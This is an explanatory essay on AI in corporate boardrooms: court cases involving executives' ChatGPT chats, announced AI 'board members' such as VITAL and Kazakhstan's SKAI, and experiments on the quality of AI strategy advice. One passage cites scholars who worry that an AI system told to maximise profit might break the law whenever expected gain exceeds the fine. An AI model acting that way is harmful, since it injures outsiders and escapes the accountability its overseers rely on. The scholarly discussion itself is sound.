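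The law has a practical reason to treat people differently from language models. The directors in *Bekier* could rely on two executives who had duties of their own, and the court punished both for failing in them. *ASIC v Bekier* (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026) reports penalties of $700,000 and a six-year disqualification for Bekier, and $400,000 and seven years for Martin. Such penalties give an officer a reason to check a report before it goes to the board. A language model has no licence or career to lose, so it matters that an officer tests and adopts its forecast before the board relies on it.

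A director whom section 141(e) does not protect is not automatically liable, because a shareholder would still have to overcome the business judgment rule. The section protects only directors, so it would not cover an executive who used ChatGPT to plan a takeover.

None of this came up in the Krafton case, because the sellers sued for breach of contract. Their contract gave them control of the studio and let them ask a court to enforce it. Landes's company could sue because the other owners had treated it unfairly as a shareholder. If Kim had used ChatGPT to choose a bad acquisition, nobody would have had such a clear claim, and the chats would probably have stayed private. The cases that reach court are therefore weak evidence of how often AI advice leads to bad strategy.

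### Why courts can read the chats

Attorney-client privilege generally keeps confidential conversations between clients and lawyers out of court when the client is seeking legal advice. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal district court in Manhattan considered in *United States v. Heppner* whether the privilege could cover a conversation with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a former executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare documents about his defence and then shared them with his lawyers.

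Rakoff ruled that the documents were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not reasonably expect the chats to stay confidential when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data. Sending the results to a lawyer afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff also denied them the separate protection for material prepared for litigation, because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. The ruling left open what would happen if a lawyer had told a client to use the tool. It is one trial court's decision, and Dhanawade and colleagues describe this area of law as developing rapidly.

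If Kim had asked Krafton's lawyers his questions, privilege would ordinarily have covered the exchange. He asked ChatGPT instead, so the other side could use the surviving chats as evidence of his motives. Dhanawade and colleagues advise companies to treat AI chats like any other unprivileged message. They also warn that deleting chats can make matters worse. They expected Kim's deletions to come up in the second phase of the case, but the settlement cancelled that phase.

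Access to these chats makes misconduct easier to discover afterward. If companies respond to *Heppner* mainly by having lawyers supervise sensitive prompts, some of that access may disappear. The advice companies get from chatbots might also improve if the lawyers review its substance as well as keeping it confidential.

### Do the recommended safeguards work?

Lawyers who write about these cases and about AI in boardrooms mostly recommend the same precautions. A company should have a written policy on who may use which tools, a person should check the output, and directors and executives should tell the board when AI has shaped a proposal. These precautions are sensible, but they would have helped far more in some of these cases than in others.

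Checking would probably have helped at Lanmar, where one call to a company lawyer could have exposed the mistake about employment law. Telling the board would have done little, since two of the three directors were using ChatGPT against the third. At Krafton, a rule about checking facts would have changed almost nothing. ChatGPT was right that the earnout was hard to cancel, Park had said much the same about dismissals, and Kim went ahead anyway. He also wasn't hiding the AI's role from his closest colleagues, since he sent the plan to one of them. Disclosure might have worked if it had brought the plan to directors who were independent of Kim and willing to stop him.

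A written policy also does little if nobody enforces it, and few of the boards in OnBoard's survey enforced one. Respondents rated those few boards favourably, which is still the best evidence that policies help, but it is weak.

None of this evidence shows whether a policy leads to better decisions. A company could test this without much difficulty by giving two groups of directors the same board papers, with an AI summary that leaves out a serious warning, and requiring only one group to check the summary against the papers. If that group found the warning no more often than the other, the protection the policy gives the company would be mainly a formality.

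## Has an AI system ever held a seat on a company board?

In the Krafton and Lanmar cases, ChatGPT had no official position, but a few organisations say they have given one to an AI system. SKAI has come closest to being an AI director. The government of Kazakhstan appointed it to the board of the country's sovereign wealth fund in 2025, with a right to vote. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks the law. The other well-known examples were never legally directors, though press reports often list them as such.

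Calling an AI system a "board member" tells readers little about what it does. More useful questions are what the system computed, whether its vote had legal force, whether any decision depended on that vote, and who gained from the announcement.

### VITAL and the claim of an equal vote

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm that invested in treatments for age-related diseases, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. According to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*, VITAL scanned a young company's financing, clinical trials, intellectual property and previous funding rounds, and recommended whether to invest. Charles Groome of Deep Knowledge Ventures told the site that VITAL was "not what you'd call AI at this stage". It only screened one kind of investment and could not discuss strategy the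 way a language model can.

Business Insider reported that VITAL would be the board's sixth member and would vote like the others. But Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member* reports that the firm expected VITAL to have an equal vote "eventually". When a reporter asked Dmitry Kaminskiy, a senior partner, whether people and a computer would sit around a table, he answered, "No, don't take it literally." He said the partners would study VITAL's analysis before each investment decision and would probably give it more weight than any other opinion. In *This algorithm now sits on a venture capital firm’s board of directors*, Klee quotes the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who called the vote a gimmick because it was no different from the board voting on an algorithm's suggestion.

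Sharkey's description also fits the law. Hong Kong lets many private companies appoint another company as a director, as long as at least one director is human, but a program is neither a human nor a company. Any vote VITAL had was an arrangement among the partners, who could end it at any time.

The firm credited VITAL with helping to approve two investments, both made before the announcement. These were in Insilico Medicine, which used computers to search for drugs against ageing, and its partner Pathway Pharmaceuticals, which used software to choose cancer treatments. The firm did not publish VITAL's recommendations or say whether its own partners would have invested anyway. A fund that specialised in this field could easily have found two linked companies without help.

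Aging Analytics, the British company that developed VITAL and was licensing it to the fund, gained a famous customer through the publicity. The fund got worldwide press coverage, and Groome said that drawing attention was part of the aim.

Five years later Alan Finkel, then Australia's chief scientist, described a much larger role for VITAL at a conference of company directors. According to AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence*, he said VITAL could not legally be a director, but the human directors had agreed not to invest without its approval. Such a veto would be far more powerful than a vote, because it could block any investment the directors wanted to make. If five people and VITAL decided by simple majority, VITAL's vote would matter only when the people split three to two in favour of investing.

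In that account, Finkel named no investment that VITAL had blocked, and he was probably repeating what the firm had told him. He also said a successor, Vital 2.0, was ready, and that the firm's chief executive expected companies to run without human involvement within ten years. It is unclear what happened to either version after 2019.

### Management teams, a virtual chief executive and an observer

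Companies later appointed several other systems to management teams, which have no legal power to act as the board. In October 2016 the Finnish IT company Tieto appointed a system called Alicia T to the leadership team of its new data business, according to the Central Asian news site Fergana News. Tieto said that Alicia T could join conversations and vote. But senior management decides what powers a unit's leadership team has, so a vote there has no special standing in company law. Tieto did not describe a decision that Alicia T had changed, and the appointment helped promote a business that sold data services.

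Salesforce's Einstein is more likely to have influenced an executive. In 2018 Marc Benioff, the company's chief executive, said that he brought Einstein to his weekly meeting of senior managers and consulted it after they had spoken. Einstein forecast sales from company data, and in one meeting it predicted that a manager would miss a target he had promised to reach. This is a plausible use, because a sales forecast can later be compared with actual sales. But Einstein had no vote, and the account comes from Benioff, whose company sells Einstein.

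In 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese games company listed in Hong Kong, named a "virtual humanoid robot" called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. NetDragon said Tang Yu would speed up routine work and supply data for daily decisions. The title did not make Tang Yu a director, and the people on the parent company's board kept their powers. Some news reports linked the appointment to a later rise in NetDragon's share price, but the company never showed that Tang Yu's decisions contributed to it. The announcement helped NetDragon present itself as a leader in AI and virtual worlds.

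Aiden Insight, the AI observer at Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC), comes closest to a boardroom. The lawyer Ospanov (2025) explains in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that the technology company G42 developed it and IHC announced it in 2024 as a "board observer". It monitors the directors' discussion, picks out themes, and offers analysis and recommendations as they talk. Observers attend meetings without voting, so the title let IHC avoid the legal problem. According to Fergana News, IHC introduced a second version in 2025 that runs on the company's own computers, answers questions about financial indicators and analyses its whole portfolio.

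Aiden Insight could still influence directors, perhaps a good deal, because it can comment before they have made up their minds. But IHC has not identified any decision that it changed. G42 gained a prominent customer in IHC, though Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chaired both companies.

Most of these announcements came from companies that sold AI or had close ties to one that did. The systems may still be useful, but this commercial interest explains why a company would announce a "board member" when it would be more accurate to say it had bought analysis software.

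### SKAI's appointment and what it runs on

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, holds the state's stakes in its oil, uranium, railway and airline companies, among others. On 25 September 2025 the government, the fund's only shareholder, removed one director, which left six, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). A week later the fund presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) calls SKAI a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights.

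SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reports that Kazakhstan created the model with the Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee. The fund says SKAI analyses regulations, the fund's internal rules and the board's decisions since 2008. The fund uploaded all the board's documents from those years and says it trained SKAI on them, which could mean adjusting the model itself or just giving it an archive to search. SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies, and has no access to the open internet.

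The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's page *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* claims that SKAI can process financial and market data in real time, forecast risks, and produce a reasoned decision on every agenda item. The page also claims that SKAI is accurate and independent enough to reduce the influence of "human factors", but gives no test results.

### What SKAI did in its first meetings

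SKAI first took part in a board meeting in October 2025, when the directors reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. The prime minister, who chairs the board, stressed the importance of buying from domestic producers. SKAI reported that these purchases had risen 75%, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, and that the fund would far exceed its plan for the year.

The growth figure matches the two totals, but the contract counts in the same report look odd. The number of contracts rose from 414 to 7,227, which means the average contract shrank to about a tenth of its earlier value, while the number of suppliers fell slightly. This could be a misprint or a change in how the fund counts contracts. A careful director would have asked which, but the government's published account doesn't mention anyone asking. A spreadsheet could have produced the same figures, so the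 report didn't require a board member.

Birchall reports that the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, said SKAI "voted on all the items" at this meeting. The fund's managing director for digitalisation gave a fuller account in January 2026, reported in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). By then SKAI had taken part in six meetings with three to seven items each, so it had voted between 18 and 42 times. It gave an opinion on each item and then voted based on that opinion. It voted in favour of almost all the items, as the other directors did.

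There is no sign that SKAI's vote decided anything. Decisions need a simple majority, so its vote could be decisive only if the other six directors split three to three. Its written opinions might have persuaded someone, but near-unanimous votes can't show that, or that SKAI reasons independently. Boards approve most of what management brings them, so a model that has learned from 17 years of one board's decisions may simply have learned that proposals get approved. The few items SKAI did not vote for would be more informative, especially if the fund published SKAI's opinions on them.

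SKAI is also less independent than its original title suggests. The board is supposed to supervise the fund's management, but management runs SKAI. It depends on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's companies and, according to the digitalisation director, on a model owned by a government ministry. A person who relied this much on management and the shareholder would have trouble qualifying as an independent director. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never know how those prompts are framed. The people who control the prompts may influence SKAI's vote more than the model does.

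### Why the regulator says the appointment is unlawful

Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law on joint stock companies allows only human beings ("natural persons") to be directors. When an association of minority shareholders questioned SKAI's appointment, the fund pointed to a separate law on the sovereign wealth fund, under which the sole shareholder elects the board's chair and members. Ospanov finds this unconvincing because the separate law specifies who chooses the directors but has no special rule about who can be one, and the general company law applies wherever the separate law doesn't replace it. The fund's reading would also let the government appoint a company as a director, which the general company law doesn't allow.

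The financial regulator reached the same conclusion in a reply that the association published in January 2026. According to the Russian news agency TASS, the regulator said the natural-person rule is mandatory for every joint stock company, whoever owns it. It added that an independent director needs professional judgement and must be personally responsible for how they use it. The association also asked the prosecutor general to assess the appointment.

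Ospanov raises practical problems too. A director isn't allowed to delegate the job, yet people have to upload SKAI's documents and set up its participation in meetings. If the board votes by post, someone would have to sign SKAI's ballot, and it isn't clear whether that ballot would count towards the quorum, the minimum number of votes needed for a valid decision. These problems matter because the board can approve very large transactions, including buying stakes of 10% or more in other companies. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund to ask for written promises of compensation in case a court later cancels a decision.

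Even if the rule is clear, that risk seems small for now because few people have both the right to enforce it and a reason to do so. Under the law Ospanov describes, a shareholder can challenge a board decision, and so can a director who voted against it or missed the meeting. The fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, and its directors rarely disagree. Anyone who sued would also have to explain why SKAI's vote mattered when the human directors already had a majority without it.

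### From independent director to pilot

The fund told the stock exchange in 2025 that SKAI was an independent director. Later documents describe its role more cautiously. In 2026 Kazakhstan's state railway, which the fund owns, prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong and had to describe its owner to investors. The draft, available as HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, lists four independent directors and, separately, SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis". Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a page on the fund's website, still listed SKAI as a member in August 2026, but without the "Independent Director" label given to four of the people listed. Neither page explains the change. The regulator's objection is the most likely reason, although SKAI is still not a natural person under the new description.

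The fund has since had more serious problems. In November 2026 the authorities arrested Zhakupov and the head of the state railway and charged both with corruption, according to Reuters' *Kazakhstan appoints ex-Astana mayor to head sovereign wealth fund after corruption arrests*. The charges are unproven, and Reuters could not reach the accused or their representatives for comment. No report connects the case with SKAI, and it isn't known whether SKAI ever received relevant information.

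On 1 December Tokayev appointed a new chief executive through the government and called for wide reform of the fund. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that he criticised its ineffective boards of directors, overlapping management jobs and conflicts of interest in procurement. He also said that AI must not become a toy, according to the Kazakh news site Zakon.kz, though he did not mention SKAI. The fund had promised that SKAI would improve its governance and transparency. The president's criticism a year later makes it hard to argue that an AI board member fixed much, though it doesn't prove that SKAI failed.

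The announcement came just after Tokayev set a three-year goal of making Kazakhstan a fully digital country. SKAI let the fund show its support for that goal while advertising a national language model and a supercomputer. Kazakhtelecom rents out three-quarters of the supercomputer's capacity to commercial customers, according to Kazakhstan Today.

### Should the law allow AI directors?

Delaware, Germany and Australia, like Kazakhstan, require directors to be human. Britain and Hong Kong let some companies appoint another company as a director, but require at least one human director as well. The main reason for these rules is accountability, since penalties like those in the Star case can deter a person but not a language model. A company that serves as a director at least has assets and people behind it.

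Legal scholars disagree more about how long the present rule will suit the way companies work than about the rule itself. Florian Möslein (2018), in *Robots in the Boardroom*, distinguishes AI that assists directors, AI that works alongside them and AI that decides on its own. Existing law can handle assistance fairly well, because human directors stay responsible for what they delegate. Autonomous decisions are harder to handle because company law relies on duties and liabilities designed for people.

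In *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019), Martin Petrin expects AI eventually to take over much of the work of directors and managers. Boards exist partly because several people bring different knowledge and can check one another and the chief executive. If one system could do all of this, Petrin argues, the board and management might merge into a single function. This is a serious argument for rethinking the board, but it assumes that the system is reliable and needs no outside supervision. SKAI shows the difficulty, because managers control the system that is supposed to help the board supervise them.

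John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller suggest in *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020) that AI might first replace human directors in subsidiaries with very narrow tasks, such as holding a patent or leasing out an aircraft. These companies make few decisions, and people could specify most of them in advance. They worry mainly about harm to outsiders. A system told to maximise profit might break the law whenever the expected gain exceeded the expected fine, without the shame or fear of prison that restrains many people. Armour and Eidenmüller therefore expect the law to focus more on the goals companies give these systems and on who pays for the harm they cause.

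The best argument for allowing AI directors is that it would make AI's influence on board decisions visible. Companies can already let a model make a decision that human directors then formally approve, and VITAL's reported veto would have worked this way. A law that recognised the model's role could require the company to keep the model's prompts, test it and insure against its mistakes, but the law could impose all of these duties without giving the model a seat. A seat would also give the model a vote, which could make human directors feel less responsible for the result. Finkel also imagined the same director software serving millions of companies and being upgraded every night. A single flaw in such software could reach all of their boards at once.

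For now, keeping the natural-person rule and regulating how boards use AI seems the better choice. The case for changing the rule would be stronger if AI systems had a long public record of good decisions in simple subsidiaries, and if insurance or the parent company's assets reliably covered any damage the systems caused. Pippa Begg, who runs the board-software company Board Intelligence and would presumably profit from more AI in boardrooms, told Birchall that a formal vote for AI would be "a dangerous leap".

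### A formal seat compared with unrecorded influence

Krafton followed most of a plan that ChatGPT wrote, although ChatGPT had no title at the company. No known decision has depended on SKAI's title or vote, and one vote among seven rarely changes a result. A model that helps choose the options can have more influence than one that votes on them, as in the hospital-equipment example.

A seat also attracts scrutiny. Because Samruk-Kazyna announced SKAI's appointment, shareholders could complain, a regulator could reply and journalists could ask how it voted. None of that happens when a director pastes a board paper into a personal AI account. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. The AI could then have the deciding influence, which SKAI has apparently never had, but the minutes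 might record only how the people voted.

At Samruk-Kazyna, the board seat may matter less than the group's other uses of AI. Zhakupov told the government that AI would take part in 70% of the group's management decisions within two years, according to Kazakhstan Today. He also used the name SKAI for a wider set of systems, including a data platform already connected to the national oil, gas and electricity companies. "Take part" could mean anything from formatting a table to choosing an investment. But if managers base their proposals on the platform's figures, it can influence what the board sees before the SKAI on the board votes.

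## How good is AI advice on strategy and investment?

If nobody records that a model influenced a decision, nobody can trace a mistake back to the model, so the quality of its advice matters a great deal. The evidence on quality is mixed. In a field experiment in Kenya, advice from GPT-4 seems to have helped business owners who were already doing well and hurt those who were struggling. Consultants who used GPT-4 did better work on one task but were wrong more often on another. In later tests, models beat managers at predicting which projects would raise the most money. The strongest 2026 models ran a simulated software company at a large profit in some attempts and bankrupted it in others. None of these studies tested advice to the board of a large company.

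### Why strategy advice is hard to grade

A company may wait years to learn whether a strategic decision was right. If a hospital-equipment maker buys a rival, it could take five years to find out whether it paid too much, and by then interest rates, regulators and competitors will also have affected the result. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) names this delayed and noisy feedback as one reason strategic decisions are difficult. Even then, a purchase that earns 6% a year was a good decision only if the alternatives would have earned less, which the company can't observe.

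Large decisions are also too rare for luck to average out. Suppose half of all big acquisitions succeed, and AI advice would raise that to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about this many acquisitions with AI advice, and the same number without it:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

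A company that made two big acquisitions a year would take 384 years to complete this experiment. Its leaders therefore can't tell from their own record whether a model improves their decisions, even if the improvement is large.

Performance is much easier to measure when feedback is quick. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 360 people three laboratory tasks, and most of the models outperformed the people. In one task, players chose repeatedly from four decks of cards with hidden payoffs. They saw the result of each choice at once and could use it in the next, whereas an executive deciding whether to enter a market gets no such practice.

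Strategy researchers have mostly measured short-term results, such as a small firm's revenue, a share price, an expert's opinion of a plan or the cash in a simulated company. Real revenue is the most convincing of these, but only a few experiments have measured it.

### Advice to small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes the most realistic test of AI business advice discussed here. The researchers recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, and most made a monthly profit of between about $15 and $340. A randomly chosen group received a GPT-4-based assistant on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received a standard business guide, though people rarely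 read such guides.

Participants reported their revenue and profit in four surveys over the next two months. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). This is consistent with a modest benefit, perhaps as large as that of ordinary business training, but not with the gains of around 0.5 standard deviations that other researchers had found when workers used AI for tasks such as writing and customer support.

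The average combined opposite results for weaker and stronger businesses. Among owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the experiment, those with the assistant did nearly 10% worse than those with the guide. Among owners above the median, those with the assistant did about 15% better. The loss is more certain than the gain, because its confidence interval excludes zero, while the interval for the gain just includes it.

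In the 2024 draft, the researchers suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026), instead attributes the difference to which suggestions the owners chose to act on. Differences in the questions they asked or the advice they received do not appear to explain it.

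### How the same advice can help one owner and hurt another

Choosing among suggestions could produce this pattern. Suppose the assistant gives two shop owners the same 20 suggestions. Ten would each add 3% to monthly profit. The other ten, such as buying stock that doesn't sell, would each cut it by 5%. Each owner acts on ten of the 20.

The weaker owner can't tell good suggestions from bad and picks five of each, so her profit falls by 10% (5 × 3% − 5 × 5%). The stronger owner knows her customers well enough to pick eight good suggestions and two bad ones, so her profit rises by 14% (8 × 3% − 2 × 5%). The average for the two owners is a gain of 2%, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

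More generally, if an owner acts on *n* suggestions and a share *p* of them are good, profit changes by

*n* × [*pg* − (1 − *p*)*b*]

where *g* is the gain from a good suggestion and *b* is the loss from a bad one. The owner breaks even when *p* = *b* / (*g* + *b*). In the example this is 5/8, so she needs to choose well more than 62.5% of the time to benefit at all. An owner who ignored the assistant would have lost nothing.

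The formula also shows why a result from GPT-4 may not hold for current models. If 70% of a better model's suggestions were good, an owner who picked ten at random would expect to gain 6%. The weaker owner would no longer need good judgement to gain from the advice. Neither version of the Kenyan paper tests 2026 models, so it is unclear whether their business advice has improved that much.

Large companies may choose better than a young shop owner because their analysts and lawyers can examine a suggestion before anyone acts on it. But large companies make fewer and larger choices. In the example, good and bad suggestions partly offset each other over ten small changes, whereas a board that approves one bad acquisition may have nothing to offset it.

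### Startups that learned where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) found much larger gains in an experiment with 515 high-growth startups. Treated startups earned 1.9 times the revenue of the control group, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to gain paying customers. They also sought 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for workers stayed the same.

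The experiment measured the value of knowing where to use AI, so it doesn't show that AI advice nearly doubles revenue. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, a summary from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, where one of the researchers works, explains that both groups received access to leading AI models and technical training. Only the treatment group received case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the control group attended general workshops on entrepreneurship. The treatment group therefore learned where to use AI from the case studies, not from a model's advice on strategy.

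The startups in the treatment group found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. Some may have asked a model for strategic advice, but the published summary doesn't separate the effect of that advice from the effect of other uses, such as automating invoices. One company in the programme used AI to sort tenders, check compliance and price bids. It grew from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks, with four paying customers.

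The gains were also concentrated among the most successful firms, at or above the 90th percentile. If nine startups earned $10,000 each and a tenth earned $100,000, a treatment that raised only the tenth startup's revenue, to $271,000, would still make average revenue 1.9 times higher. The real results were surely less extreme, but a typical startup probably gained much less than the headline figure.

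Both experiments are more encouraging for strong businesses than for weak ones. The Kenyan owners could all get the same kind of advice, and the startups could all use the models. How each business used the AI seems to have mattered more than having access to it.

### Executives who forecast a share price

Professionals at larger companies have also taken part in experiments, but these measured their answers to a set task, not their companies' later performance. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some then discussed the forecast with colleagues, others consulted ChatGPT, and all of them forecast again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their second forecasts were less accurate than their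 first. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

This study is the closest one here to executives using a chatbot for an investment decision, but its result on accuracy is weaker than the number of participants suggests. They all forecast Nvidia's share price, so that one price determined who was right. If it had risen sharply, the optimists would have been more accurate. Showing that ChatGPT makes forecasts worse in general would require forecasts for many companies, including some whose shares rose.

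The shift towards optimism is the more useful finding because it doesn't depend on what the share price did next. The researchers suggest three explanations, any of which could be right: ChatGPT relied on past trends, executives gave it too much authority, and colleagues restrain one another in a way a chatbot doesn't. The same shift would matter a great deal in an acquisition, because a chief executive who proposes a deal is usually optimistic about it already.

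### Consultants with a misleading case

In the best-known experiment with professionals, conducted at the consultancy BCG in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) summarises it.

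One assignment was to develop and market a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier test improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the upper half.

The other assignment was a brand strategy case with a right answer. The spreadsheets pointed to one conclusion, but interview notes contained a clue that changed it. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the answer right, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the clue, and many consultants deferred to its analysis. The short training session on prompts evidently did not prevent this, which matters for companies that plan to train directors before giving them an AI tool.

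Those consultants also finished faster, and graders rated the quality of their written recommendations higher, according to *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026). A board reading those recommendations could easily have found the wrong answer more convincing than the right one. The danger is greatest when management has left the important fact in an appendix, as happened with some of the warnings at Star Entertainment.

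Lower-performing consultants gained most from GPT-4 on the product assignment, but lower-performing business owners in Kenya did worse with AI advice. This is probably because the consultants could put GPT-4's text into the graded report, whereas the owners had to decide which suggestions to follow, carry them out and live with the results. Company leaders are closer to the owners, because shareholders' returns depend on how decisions turn out rather than on the quality of the board paper.

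Allen and McDonald describe an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, in which GPT-4 raised the quality of product proposals by 0.37 standard deviations. Independent experts judged the proposals, so the result doesn't show that the products would have sold.

### Predicting which projects will raise money

Models have done better when researchers asked them directly for predictions. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) chose 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the results. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers turned each model's comparisons into a ranking and later checked it against the amounts the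 projects raised.

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. It put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order. The researchers gave the same task to 346 managers recruited online and asked three investors with MBAs to rank the projects. The human correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the best person got roughly 60% of pairs right. Combining people with models did no better than the best model alone.

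The Kickstarter models predicted events that had not yet happened, and did it well, which is strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat what they have read. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg have argued that AI looks backwards and imitates, whereas people can reason forwards and create something new. The Kickstarter models predicted how a crowd would react to a pitch, and millions of examples of what people like could help with that. Felin and Holweg's argument may still apply when a company wants a strategy its rivals have not thought of.

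The study also covered only thirty projects, and because many models competed, the winner's score probably includes some luck. The study is still a draft, though the University of Michigan publicised it in Smelser's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (2026). Using an accurate model also does not guarantee that an executive will predict accurately. The draft cites research in which people who used a language model considered a different range of factors but did not necessarily predict better.

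### Judging business plans

Earlier studies compared models with experts because the real results were not available. For a 2024 paper, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim worked with a startup accelerator, a programme that trains and funds young companies, to compare entrepreneurs' plans with plans produced by a model. They also used a startup competition to compare a model's scores with those of investors. Allen and McDonald report that evaluators preferred the plans edited by GPT-3.5, but by a small margin of 0.14 standard deviations. They also report a correlation of 0.52 between GPT-3.5's scores and the experts' scores, which means the model's scores accounted for about 27% of the variation in the experts' scores.

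Allen and McDonald describe a 2025 study in which Anil Doshi and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 60 startup business models and asked several language models to choose between them in pairs. Individual judgements were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings resembled those of human strategy experts. The same was true for 60 real plans from a university competition. This suggests that a company shouldn't put much weight on a single answer, since asking again could give a different one.

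Agreement with experts is a weak test of advice because the experts may be wrong. The people in the Kickstarter contest were poor forecasters, and a model that agreed with them perfectly would have been just as poor. These papers mattered in 2024 and 2025 because they showed that models could handle strategic material at all, but they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Studies that grade people's plans are also a poor guide to this. One example is *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), a study of 52 students in which those who practised with an AI tool scored 7.1 percentage points higher.

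### Strategy in a battery company

A simulation gives quick feedback and lets researchers run the same decision many times. Allen and McDonald tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player manages a battery maker for eight years and divides a research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new one. The new technology needs several years of investment before it pays off. Around the fourth year, foreign competition reduces sales of the established technology. The researchers changed the names and rewrote the introduction so the models would not recognise the exercise.

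Each model's score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. The earliest models did badly, but several released by early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, beat the average of 249 MBA students. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all released in mid or late 2025, scored below both the earlier models and the students, even though newer models were generally better at science and mathematics.

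The weaker of the newer models tended to make good profits from the old technology and neglect the new one. A company that did the same could be left with a declining business. But the simulation's designers built it to teach the danger of ignoring new technology. In real life many new technologies fail, so a manager who declined to fund them would sometimes be right. The instructions also didn't specify what to maximise, so a model that pursued profit was still following them.

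The researchers checked this by adding a sentence to the prompt that told the models to focus on the new technology. GPT-5 and the other newer models improved slightly but still did worse than the best earlier models had done without the instruction. o3-mini, which had ranked first, invested too much in the new technology and did much worse. A chief executive who mentions in passing that the board is excited about a new market could distort a model's advice in a similar way without realising it.

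### Models as chief executives

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested models from 2026, which Allen and McDonald did not, in a simulation where a model runs a subscription software company for 500 days. The model starts with $1 million and no customers, and it sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It has to use sales data and social media to estimate how satisfied customers are and how much they would pay. Competitors improve, customers' tastes change, and the simulation ends if the cash runs out.

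The researchers tested 16 models three times each. The table shows a selection.

| Who ran the company | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |
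| Fixed rules without a language model | $15.8 million | Not given |

Only the first three models ended any run with more money than they started with. The newest models did best, so the decline in the battery simulation doesn't seem to be a general trend. But judging them by their best run overstates how well they did. GPT-5.6 Sol made over $10 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. A company gets only one attempt, so its owners should care at least as much about the bad runs as the best one.

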